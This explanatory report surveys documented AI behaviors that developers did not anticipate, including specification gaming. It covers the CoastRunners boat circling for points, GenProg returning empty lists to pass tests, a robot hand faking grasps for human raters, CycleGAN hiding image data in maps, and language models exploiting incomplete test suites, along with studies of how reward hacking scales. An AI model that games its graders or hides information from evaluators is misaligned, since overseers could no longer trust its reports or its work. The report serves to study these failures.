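# Documented AI behaviors that their developers did not anticipate or intend

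## What counts as an unanticipated behavior

An unanticipated behavior is something an AI system does that its developers neither specified nor predicted. Researchers have reported such behavior in evolved computer programs, robots, game-playing systems and the language models behind today's chatbots. Some of it has done harm, much of it is harmless, and some has proved useful.

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. On move 37 of the second game, which it won, AlphaGo made a type of play on the fifth line that Go players learn to make only on the third or fourth. Some onlookers thought the operator had made a mistake. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Marc Lanctot, who helped build AlphaGo, recalls that he and his colleagues in London spent the next hour or two trying to work out its plan.

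The move meets the three conditions that define this report's subject. AlphaGo's developers did not write code specifying the move, they did not predict it, and outsiders can check the record of the game, which the public watched.

### Whether a machine can surprise its makers

An old objection holds that machines cannot behave in ways their developers did not anticipate. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". People have since turned this into the claim that a machine can do *only* what we order, but Alan Turing noted in a footnote to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that Lovelace's statement does not contain the word "only".

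Turing answered one version of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. Machines surprised him all the time, he wrote, mostly because he had hurriedly worked out what to expect and made mistakes. He thought the objection rested on a fallacy common among philosophers and mathematicians, that a mind that knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. He had also set up a small program on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that replied to one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict the reply to an untried number.

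*What got lost in translation*, a University of Birmingham essay, finds it peculiar that Turing replaced Lovelace's point about originating with one about surprise. That seems right as a defense of Lovelace, since someone who adds carelessly can be surprised by a column of figures even though the figures have originated nothing. But the definition depends only on whether DeepMind foresaw AlphaGo's move, which is a separate question from whether AlphaGo was creative.

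Half a century after Turing, researchers in artificial life, the field that builds lifelike systems in software, robots and chemistry, were announcing surprises too freely, which they called "emergence". In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999), Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère proposed a test with three conditions: design, observation and surprise. A designer builds the system by describing small local rules in one language, L1. An observer who knows the design fully describes the running system's behavior in a different language, L2. The observer cannot readily see how the L1 rules cause the L2 behavior, and so is surprised.

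One example from Ronald and colleagues is Langton's ant, a marker that moves one cell at a time on a grid. If it lands on a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left; if it lands on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right. After many moves, the ant starts to build a "highway", a repeating strip of fixed width that extends indefinitely in one direction. The ant passes their test because nobody foresees the highway from the two rules. A wall-following robot with one rule for avoiding obstacles and another for seeking walls fails, since anyone who knows both rules can work out the result. Simulated flocking birds passed when they first appeared in 1987, but Ronald and colleagues thought they might no longer pass, because computer graphics had made the technique familiar.

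A historical record should count a behavior as unanticipated if it departed from what its developers expected before it appeared, even if it no longer surprises anyone. Memory is an unreliable guide to those earlier expectations. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations. They acknowledge that surprise is subjective and warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened. Ronald and colleagues suggested that researchers who equate emergence with a departure from expectation should write their expectations down first.

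### Bugs, expected errors and other people's predictions

An ordinary bug does not count. When a bank's accounting program starts doing its own thing, as in the example that opens the paper by Ronald and colleagues, the programmer sighs and reaches for the debugger. Somewhere in the code there is an instruction to do the wrong thing. The programmer specified the behavior without meaning to, and can eventually point to the line. A burnt-out component does not count either; Turing called that an error of functioning, and kept it apart from errors of conclusion, in which a machine works as built and produces a false statement. What does count is a learning system that finds somebody's bug and makes use of it. The bug is in the code, but nobody wrote the exploit. (The line blurs in very large programs, where two modules that are each correct can misbehave together.)

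Expected errors don't count either. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, imagine a robot that clears litter from office floors at night, using a control program produced by simulated evolution. It picks up 72% of the litter it finds. The engineer can't predict which drink can it will miss tonight, but has told the client that it will miss some, so a missed can surprises nobody. A robot that got a good score by hiding the litter under the desks would be a surprise.

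A behavior that someone other than the system's developers predicted is harder to classify, but it counts as unanticipated because the developers made their decisions without the prediction. In a 2018 experiment with repeated games, learning agents surprised their designers by settling on tit-for-tat, a strategy that theorists had analyzed by 1981. The condition is difficult to apply to a large company, where "the developers" may be a thousand people, one of whom predicted the behavior in a memo. The fairest evidence is then what the company put in writing beforehand, for instance in a system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's testing.

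An unanticipated behavior can be a new instance of a known kind of failure, or a new kind that nobody had listed. Ronald and Sipper draw nearly the same distinction between "unsurprising surprise", which stays within known bounds, and "surprising surprise", which leaves the observer utterly taken aback. Developers can write tests for a known kind without guessing the exact instance, but they will find an unlisted kind in testing only by luck. The number of new kinds depends on how narrowly a kind is defined. Very few have appeared since the early cases if "scored well and defeated the purpose" counts as a single kind, but they appear constantly if every trick is counted separately.

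Neither grade implies that the behavior is bad. Early neural networks, programs loosely modeled on brain cells, coped with noisy input better than engineers had expected, and Ronald and Sipper say this helped bring the technology into commercial text-recognition products. Expected behavior can also be unacceptable, since car brakes that fail exactly as often as the manufacturer calculated could still be unfit to sell. Whether a behavior is acceptable depends on its consequences, so people have to judge that separately from whether anyone expected it.

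### Why designers cannot write the behavior down

DeepMind's programmers wrote a procedure that searched for good ways of playing Go, rather than choosing AlphaGo's moves themselves. Most systems with a record of unanticipated behavior were produced by similar procedures. Each procedure has an objective, which is a number it is designed to increase.

Evolutionary search resembles animal breeding. The program starts with a population of candidates, such as controllers for a legged robot, runs each one and gives it a score, called its fitness. For walking, an obvious score is the distance the robot covers before it falls. The program then copies the high scorers, alters the copies at random, and runs the new generation. Lehman and colleagues also describe experiments with no scoring formula, in which digital organisms compete for processor time or storage space and those that copy themselves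 persist. In either case the designer decides how variation and selection work, but does not choose which variant wins.

In reinforcement learning an agent, meaning a system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, learns by trial and error. After its actions it receives a number, the reward. Its policy, π, is the rule that takes it from what it observes to what it does next, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

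$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ means the average over everything that may happen when the agent follows π. A household robot might get positive reward as a mug comes closer to the sink and negative reward if the mug breaks. The formula has no term for how the mug should travel. Turing had sketched the basic mechanism in 1950, describing a machine in which a reward signal makes whatever came just before it more likely to happen again and a punishment signal makes it less likely.

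Language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, developers feed internet-scale text to a neural network and gradually adjust its very large number of internal values until it predicts the next fragment of text well. The resulting model can continue text of many kinds. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent. Developers give it sample conversations to imitate, score its answers, and apply reinforcement learning to skills such as mathematics and coding, where a program can often check the result. The test, person or other model that does the scoring is called the grader.

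Search and training don't produce a document in which a designer could look up what the system will do. Lehman and colleagues cite a well-known result in theoretical computer science, that for many programs nobody can predict the outcome without running them. That result alone doesn't fully explain the surprises, because payroll software is also a program, and it mostly does what its programmers expect. They built it to be predictable, out of parts that a person can reason about, whereas search and training keep whatever scores well, even if nobody can understand it. In Ronald and Sipper's story, if the client changes the requirements for the litter robot, the engineer can only run the evolution again, since nobody can find the part of the controller that is responsible for litter.

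Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict the pupil's behavior. The second point matters as much as the first, because developers do foresee a lot of what their systems do and can measure much of the rest before release.

### Where the cases come from

For years, researchers passed most of these stories on by word of mouth. When a system ruins an experiment by finding a loophole, the researcher tends to see it as a nuisance, closes the loophole, and publishes the rerun. Two collections have since recorded many of the stories.

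Lehman and colleagues sent a call for submissions to the mailing lists of people who work on digital evolution. From 90 submissions, they chose 32 anecdotes, representing more than 50 researchers, for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Contributors of the chosen anecdotes became co-authors. The collection, published in a journal in 2020, covers only evolutionary methods, but it includes both failures and pleasant surprises, such as evolved solutions that turned out to resemble ones in nature.

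Dharna and colleagues published the sequel in August 2026 and widened its scope to the rest of machine learning. It collects 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are newly documented, and the other ten come from papers, blog posts and interviews; an appendix gives the origin of each. The compilers asked for any case in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". They posted the request on social media, circulated it through their own networks, and wrote directly to people who had told them such stories in conversation. They wanted behavior that turned up while people were working on something else, so with one exception they left out staged tests, in which researchers build a scenario to see whether a model will blackmail or deceive someone.

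A third, more specialized resource is Victoria Krakovna's *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018), a list to which anyone can submit examples. Specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, means scoring well on the objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Krakovna includes only clear hacks, which rules out solutions that are merely poor and would also rule out Move 37, since it helped AlphaGo win as intended.

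First-hand testimony from researchers is strong evidence that a behavior was unanticipated, because only they know what they expected. It is weaker evidence of the behavior itself than a log or a published experiment, and the anecdotes vary considerably in which of these three kinds of evidence supports them. The anecdotes were also published because somebody thought they were worth telling, so their number doesn't show how common such behavior is.

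### Stories that fail the test

The best-known example of this type probably never happened. In the usual telling, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs, and it did so perfectly until someone noticed that the tank pictures were all taken on cloudy days and the empty ones on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks. Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected versions from several decades and found that they differ in nearly every detail, including the decade, whose tanks they were, and whether the network had picked up on cloud, shadow or the way a laboratory had developed the film. No version traces back to a firsthand report.

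Branwen's best guess is that the story began with a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. Fredkin recalled in 2013 that about fifty years earlier, after a talk on tank recognition, he had stood up and suggested that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. Apparently nobody ever showed that he was right, and the project that Branwen thinks the talk was about had a preprocessing step that removed absolute brightness from the pictures. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, includes the same story as *Incident 29*, labeled "potentially apocryphal". Its editors later reclassified the entry as an "issue" when they revised their criteria.

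This type of failure does occur. Branwen points to a documented example, an image classifier that recognized horses by the copyright watermarks on their photographs. A similar story, about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, is properly sourced but doesn't count as unanticipated behavior, because the researchers deliberately trained the classifier badly to see whether people would notice.

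In 2017 researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained chatbots to negotiate with one another, and the bots drifted out of normal English. That drift counts as an unanticipated behavior, but the alarming story that later grew around it was false. Coverage in June, such as Inquirer Technology's *Facebook AI chatbots made up their own language by accident* (2017), was calm, but by early August headlines claimed that Facebook had shut the system down. Sneha (2017), in *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI After Bots Invent Own Language Unfolded*, reports a clarification from Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, that the team had reprogrammed the bots to stick to English. His colleague Mike Lewis explained, in remarks repeated by The Independent, that the team was interested in bots that could talk to people. eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry* notes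 a cause of the drift: the researchers could have awarded points for using English but did not.

In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society summit about a simulated drone whose task was to destroy missile sites, with a human giving the final order. According to PolitiFact's *US Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, he said that the drone responded to "no-go" decisions by attacking its operator and, after further training against that, by destroying the communication tower. After the story spread worldwide, the society added a correction on June 2, which Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes. According to the correction, Hamilton had misspoken, and the simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," Hamilton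 said. The drone's behavior was something a person had predicted, so it doesn't count as unanticipated.

The drone story shows that a named witness is not enough. A senior officer speaking publicly about his own field described the event, but it never happened. A well-documented case identifies the system and the people who ran it, and it rests on a record from the time, such as a log, a video, a saved game, or a paper that describes the setup. If the only support is a researcher's memory, a careful writer says so.

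### Six mechanisms

Cases that pass can be sorted by what the developers would have had to change to prevent the behavior. Dharna and colleagues reason this way about reward hacking. They distinguish bad rewards, which need replacing, from leaky environments, which need patching, but concede that the boundary is fuzzy. Extending this approach gives six partly overlapping groups.

- Flawed objectives: the number that the system is trained to increase rewards the wrong result, usually because it is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want.
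- Flawed environments: the objective is reasonable, but the simulator, the hardware or the test setup has a gap, and the system finds it.
- Unexpected ability: nothing is broken, and the system arrives at a strategy or a skill that its designers had not thought it could reach.
- Exploited graders: a language model gets high marks from a test, a person or another model without doing the work that the marks should reflect.
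- Training that spreads: training aimed at one behavior alters others, through generalization, the carrying over of learned behavior to new situations.
- Conditions met only in deployment: the behavior depends on real users, very long conversations or other software that no test before release had included.

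## Objectives that reward the wrong result

Suppose a robot's designers want it to walk. They can't write "walks" as a formula, so they pick a proxy, such as average speed. Training or evolution then tries many behaviors and keeps those that score well, including a few that are fast but nothing like walking. Lehman and colleagues think this is probably the most common way evolutionary search surprises its users.

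The general pattern, that a measure stops being reliable once somebody makes it the target, is called Goodhart's law. It applies to people too. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and raise their ratings.

A search procedure can exploit a flaw in its objective without understanding it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that if a language model's training simply keeps the outputs with high scores, a grading error that was rare at the start can become common, even if nothing in the model represents the grader's weakness.

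### A boat race, invented and real

A boat race with invented numbers shows how that can happen. The designer wants the boat to finish but rewards it for hitting targets along the course. There are 36 targets worth 10 points each, and the race takes three minutes, so a boat that hits every target and finishes earns 360 points. A lagoon off to one side has three targets that reappear ten seconds after a boat hits them. A boat that circles the lagoon every ten seconds earns 30 points a lap, or 540 points in three minutes, without finishing.

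Say that 1 boat in 100 happens to circle at first, and that boats leave copies in proportion to their scores. A circling boat leaves 540/360 = 1.5 times as many copies as a racing boat, so after $n$ generations the ratio of circling boats to racing boats is

$$\frac{1}{99}\times 1.5^{\,n}.$$

Circling boats are the majority by generation 12 and 97% of the population by generation 20.

The designer could add a bonus for finishing. Over three minutes, any bonus above 180 points makes racing better than circling. But if a boat that hasn't finished can keep going for ten minutes, circling earns 1,800 points, and the bonus has to exceed 1,440. Whether the reward favors racing therefore depends on the time limit and how quickly the targets come back, neither of which is in the reward formula.

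OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress around the course. The team assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, its average score was about 20 percent higher than that of human players.

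Google DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward, meaning a reward for steps on the way to a goal. Shaping makes learning easier, but it can change which behavior scores best unless it is "potential-based". In a potential-based scheme the designer gives every state $s$ of the game a value $\Phi(s)$, and pays the agent for the change in value as it moves from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

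The discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less, is set to 1 here for simplicity. If Φ is the distance covered along the course, the boat gains points by going forward and loses the same number by going back, so a full circle adds no net points.

Clark and Amodei suggested other remedies but did not report that they had fixed the boat's behavior. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish the race. It could learn from many similar games that the goal of a race is to finish. A person could also watch the agent and give feedback, and Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount might have been enough.

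### Other cases and their repairs

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks and scored each one by its average ground speed over its ten-second simulated lifetime. He hoped they would evolve limbs or snake-like motion. But according to Lehman and colleagues, the creatures grew tall and rigid and fell over, turning their initial height into speed, and some added a somersault to travel farther. Sims fixed this by giving each creature time to collapse before he started measuring.

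GenProg was a system that repaired faulty programs by evolving changes to them. Its fitness function scored each program by how many tests it passed, and programs with higher scores left more offspring. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order. In another project, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used almost none. The researchers eventually got properly repaired programs by rewriting the fitness function or forbidding certain behavior.

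Those scores were meant to measure the final result. Many others reward progress towards it, as the targets in CoastRunners did, and agents can exploit them in the same way if the progress can be undone and repeated. Dharna and colleagues report an example from Mikayel Samvelyan, who led work on a benchmark in which each agent controls one unit in a small StarCraft II battle. His team rewarded the agents for damage to the enemy's hit points or shields. The shields of the Protoss, one of the game's races, grow back. Agents that could have destroyed Protoss units instead kept letting them recover and damaging them again.

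Dharna and colleagues say that the team patched this but don't say how. *SMAClite* (2023) still describes the benchmark's reward as counting shield points, and warns that totals can exceed the intended maximum of 20 because health and shields regenerate, so the patch may have been limited.

Peter Whidden wanted an agent to explore the world of Pokemon Red, so he rewarded it for reaching screens it had not seen before. His program stored shrunken copies of past screens and rewarded the agent whenever the current screen had no close match among them. The agent left its starting room and reached the first town, but it stopped there beside some animated water, flowers and wandering characters, because their movements kept producing screens that counted as new. Whidden raised the threshold for novelty so that the animations no longer earned rewards, and the agent went on to explore the rest of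 the map.

In 2017, researchers tried the human feedback that Clark and Amodei had recommended, using it to train a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that looked closer to success. They saw the scene from a single camera, and the agent learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, where it looked like a grasp. The team solved this particular problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth. The agent had to satisfy a person's judgment of a video, so I think human feedback is also a proxy for the intended result.

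CycleGAN is a system for translating images from one style to another, and a program rather than a person scored its results. In a 2017 experiment, Chu and colleagues used it to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back. Its objective had two parts: the map had to pass as real to a second network, and the photograph rebuilt from it had to match the original. A simple map can't hold all the detail of a photograph, so CycleGAN encoded the detail in the map as a faint pattern that people couldn't see. Black dots on a white roof reappeared perfectly in the rebuilt photograph, although that part of the map looked solid gray. Dharna and colleagues report no fix, and a simple one is hard to see, because a map without hidden detail could not have met the second requirement.

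### Whether better designers would avoid this

All of these cases are at least partly designers' mistakes. Somebody wrote a bad formula, the system did what the formula rewarded, and the people who chose the objective are responsible for it. Sims, Whidden and the GenProg researchers all changed what they were measuring and left the learning method alone.

Experienced people still make these mistakes, so carelessness can't be the whole explanation. Peter Krcah, building on Sims's work, bred creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their center of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. To close this loophole, he instead scored the height reached by whichever block had started out lowest. Some creatures then scored nearly ten times better, but when he watched them, he saw a heavy head on a long pole, which kicked its foot off the ground and somersaulted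 without jumping.

Designers also leave out requirements that seem too obvious to mention. A team led by Christian Gagné used an evolutionary algorithm to design a lens system that met every formal requirement and beat two earlier solutions by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was over 20 meters thick.

Victoria Krakovna's list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, merged several earlier lists and held about 60 cases by 2020. Dharna and colleagues write that most experienced developers now expect a reward function to have loopholes. They advise testing a new objective repeatedly and still distrusting it after extensive testing.

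An agent rewarded only for achieving the real goal would often learn nothing. In the dungeon game NetHack, the goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. A program can easily detect success, but success is so rare that an agent rewarded for it alone gets no usable signal. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score, which rises with monsters killed, gold collected and levels descended. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters.

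StarCraft has the same difficulty. According to *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), learning from wins and losses alone is prohibitively hard in most of the benchmark's tasks, which is why it pays for damage. (A correct reward isn't a complete protection either: an agent can exploit a flaw in the simulator, or learn the wrong goal from rewards that were all correct.)

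### When a proxy is safe to optimize

If designers need proxies, they would like to know which ones are safe. Skalse and colleagues gave this question a precise form. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy π can expect under the true reward function, and $J_2(\pi)$ the total that it can expect under the proxy. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

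$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Moving from π′ to π improves the proxy score but makes the real outcome worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy gives a point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, while cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0 and 2. The better choice on the proxy is the worse one on the true reward, so the pair is hackable. If the proxy gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, provided that the robot cleans each room with certainty or not at all.

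Even that proxy fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else has a proxy score and a true reward of 0.6. One that cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen has a lower proxy score, 0.5, but a higher true reward, 1.5.

The main theorem generalizes this. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. The reason is geometric. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it visits each situation and takes each action there, with the rewards as weights:

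$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the (discounted) number of times that policy π takes action $a$ in state $s$. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in which changing these counts increases reward. Unless the two directions are the same, some small change in behavior increases one reward and decreases the other. When random policies are allowed, the agent can make small changes in any direction.

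The theorem rules out a proxy that simplifies the true reward and stays safe however hard an agent optimizes it. This holds even when considering only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies with almost no randomness. The theorem does not apply to finite sets of policies, for which some useful unhackable proxy always exists.

A proxy reward is hackable if some change in behavior would raise it while lowering the true reward, whether or not training would find that change. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, partly because it counts behavior that no training run would come across, such as a dishwashing agent that solves climate change and neglects the dishes. They also wrote in 2022 that, with some care, people had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice.

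Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a looser definition. They start from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, some existing way of behaving, and require the proxy $\tilde r$ to be correlated with the true reward $r$ when the agent behaves that way. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, the proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it, $\pi^{*}_{\tilde r}$, does worse on the true reward than the reference policy:

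$$J_r(\pi^{*}_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The looser definition better fits what happened in CoastRunners. When people play normally, hitting targets plausibly goes along with getting around the course, but the agent that maximized points raced worse than they did. The looser definition is also more useful to a designer, because it separates proxies that are harmlessly imperfect from those that leave the system worse than before.

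### Whether more capable agents do it more

A better optimizer should be better at finding ways to score well on a flawed objective while doing worse on the intended one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the first systematic test of this idea. They built nine flawed proxies for the true reward in traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy, measured the true reward separately, and varied network size by two to four orders of magnitude.

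The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, it fell suddenly when the agent reached a certain size and switched to a different strategy. One traffic agent controlled cars joining a highway. Its designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp, so the many cars on the highway never had to brake. This raised the average speed but lengthened the average commute, because the people on the ramp were stuck.

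Pan and colleagues concluded that, without countermeasures, reward hacking would probably become more pronounced as models grew, and that researchers couldn't rely on trends from smaller models to predict it. But their own results were mixed. In four cases the true reward didn't drop, and in one Riverraid task, larger networks generally did better on both the proxy and the true reward.

Later experiments with language models don't settle into one pattern. Some of them train models of several sizes against the same flawed reward, which is the closest match to the 2022 design:

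| Experiment | Sizes (parameters) | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2022 | 1.2 and 6 billion | Almost no difference in the gap between proxy and reference scores |
| *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026 | 7, 14 and 32 billion | Exploitation grows at a comparable rate |
| Beigi and colleagues, 2026 | 1.5 to 32 billion | More explicit reasoning about the tests |
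| Raychev and colleagues, 2026 | 0.6 to 8 billion | Depends on the type of judge |

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that the larger model did not go wrong much faster than the smaller one, although they had expected it to. They noted that this result contradicted some of their other internal findings and might be peculiar to their setup. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a weak grader scored models' answers to medical questions, and a panel of graders checked the points it awarded. The panel judged the larger models' answers to be better, but the share of newly awarded points that it rejected grew about as fast for them as for the smallest model.

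*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) indirectly supports the 2022 conclusion. The researchers trained coding models on an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes, and counted a program as a hack if it passed at least 80% of those tests but under 10% of the complete set. By the end of their main run, a 14-billion-parameter model was hacking in about 65% of its attempts. They also observed that larger models began to reason explicitly about the tests and how to satisfy them. This reasoning could help a model find loopholes, but it doesn't show how often the model uses them.

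*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that the effect of a larger writing model depended on how the judge reached its decision. The models wrote stories for a smaller or larger AI judge, and a separate 32-billion-parameter model supplied the reference ratings. With judges that reasoned before choosing between two stories, the largest writer's ratings reached the highest peak but started to decline after about 130 training steps, while the next largest writer's started to decline after about 320. With judges that answered immediately, larger writers got higher ratings. The reference model also answered immediately, so it may have favored the judges that worked the same way.

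Comparisons between finished models, however, suggest that more capable models reward hack less, if anything. *SpecBench* (2026) showed coding agents one set of tests and withheld another. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests. Every agent scored lower on the hidden tests, but the stronger agents' scores dropped less. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant trend in reward hacking over time across developers, but found that it declined with capability among Anthropic's reasoning models.

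These results are compatible. A more capable model is better at finding loopholes, but it is also better at doing the task as intended, so it needs them less. Finished models also differ in how they were trained, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of capability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of this research, does not infer a general effect of scale for a similar reason, and cites a comparison within one model family that suggests how much training can matter. On a test of tool use, DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, while a sibling model trained with reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%.

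## Flaws in simulators, hardware and test setups

A system pursuing a good objective can still behave in unanticipated ways if its environment allows more than the designers realize. Suppose the designers want agents to hide, and reward them for staying out of sight. The reward matches the goal, but the designers also assume that the playground has edges and solid walls, and that players have to push off from the floor to move. The simulator enforces only the assumptions that somebody programmed. Dharna and colleagues point out that human players respect many unwritten limits out of common sense and physical intuition, while an agent is constrained only by the limits in the code.

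### Hide-and-seek

In the best-known experiment of this kind, OpenAI researchers trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a physics simulator (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*). Each team had one to three agents, and the arena contained movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Agents could grab objects or lock them in place. At each step, the hiders gained a point if they were all out of sight and lost a point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward, and neither team was rewarded for touching boxes. The seekers could not act for the first 40% of the game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

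In the earliest versions, according to Dharna and colleagues, the playground had no edge. Hiders always won because they used their head start to grab a wall, then ran backward forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reports instead that hiders ran off with a box, and only in rare cases. The researchers added walls around the area and a 10-point penalty for any agent that strayed too far outside an 18-meter square. Similar behavior returned when they tried an arena without walls and with one agent per team, where hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields.

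In the standard arena, the game developed much as the researchers had hoped. The agents began by running and chasing. After about 25 million games, hiders were pushing boxes together and locking them to make forts. After another 75 million, seekers learned to drag a ramp to a fort and jump in. Ten million games later, hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before they built anything. None of this surprised the team, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and Baker and colleagues believed the ramp defense would be the last stage.

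After 380 million games of simulated hide-and-seek, seekers started bringing a box to one of the locked ramps. They climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box and rode it across the arena to the hiders' fort, which OpenAI called box surfing. This worked because the agents' movement action applied a force directly to their own bodies, whether or not they were on the ground, and grabbing an object bound it to them. A seeker on top of a box could therefore grab it and move, taking the box along. A person standing on a crate can't drag it across a room by pulling on it, because the pull on the crate and the crate's pull on the person cancel out. OpenAI wrote that the agents had found strategies "we did not know our environment supported".

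After about 458 million games, the hiders learned to defend against box surfing by locking every box before building, but teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock them all. Baker and colleagues count box surfing as one of six stages of increasingly sophisticated strategy, and they also list it among the unwanted exploits that future environments should prevent.

Other exploits involved collisions. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner of the arena at an angle that sent it through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. This probably worked because a physics engine calculates contact at short intervals and lets objects overlap slightly before it pushes them apart. A hard enough push into a corner can then carry an object so deep into the wall that it comes out on the far side. The same kind of error may explain how seekers launched themselves upward by running at a wall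 with a ramp at the right angle.

In a variant of the game, the hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food from the seekers, and the researchers expected them to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and walled them in with long boxes. The rules froze the seekers during this phase, but the hiders could still push them like any other object. Baker and colleagues call this behavior "completely surprising to us".

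### Circuits that used the laboratory

The people who wrote MuJoCo could in principle list everything its code allows, but nobody can do this for a physical chip. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to configure a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose small cells can take on different functions and connections under software control. He wanted a circuit that gave a steady high voltage for one of two tones (1 and 10 kilohertz) and a steady low voltage for the other.

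Telling the tones apart requires measuring time, and Thompson provided no clock. The circuit could use only a corner of the chip with 100 cells. Each cell passed a signal on in less than 5 nanoseconds, while the tones repeated every 1 and 0.1 milliseconds. Many people thought the task was impossible. Each generation had 50 candidates, each a string of 1,800 bits that configured the cells. A computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of sound, and scored the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the best circuit appeared perfect.

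Thompson then tested which cells the circuit needed by fixing the outputs of randomly chosen cells at constant values and keeping them fixed if the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells were necessary. Several of those had no connected path by which they could affect the circuit's output, yet fixing one of them badly degraded the circuit.

The chip's designers had treated each cell as a logic gate that communicates only through its wires, but a cell is physically a group of transistors. Thompson suspected that neighboring cells were affecting one another through the shared power supply or electromagnetic fields. Bird and Layzell add in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that the timing relied on a subtle analog property, possibly the small amounts of charge stored in the chip's structure.

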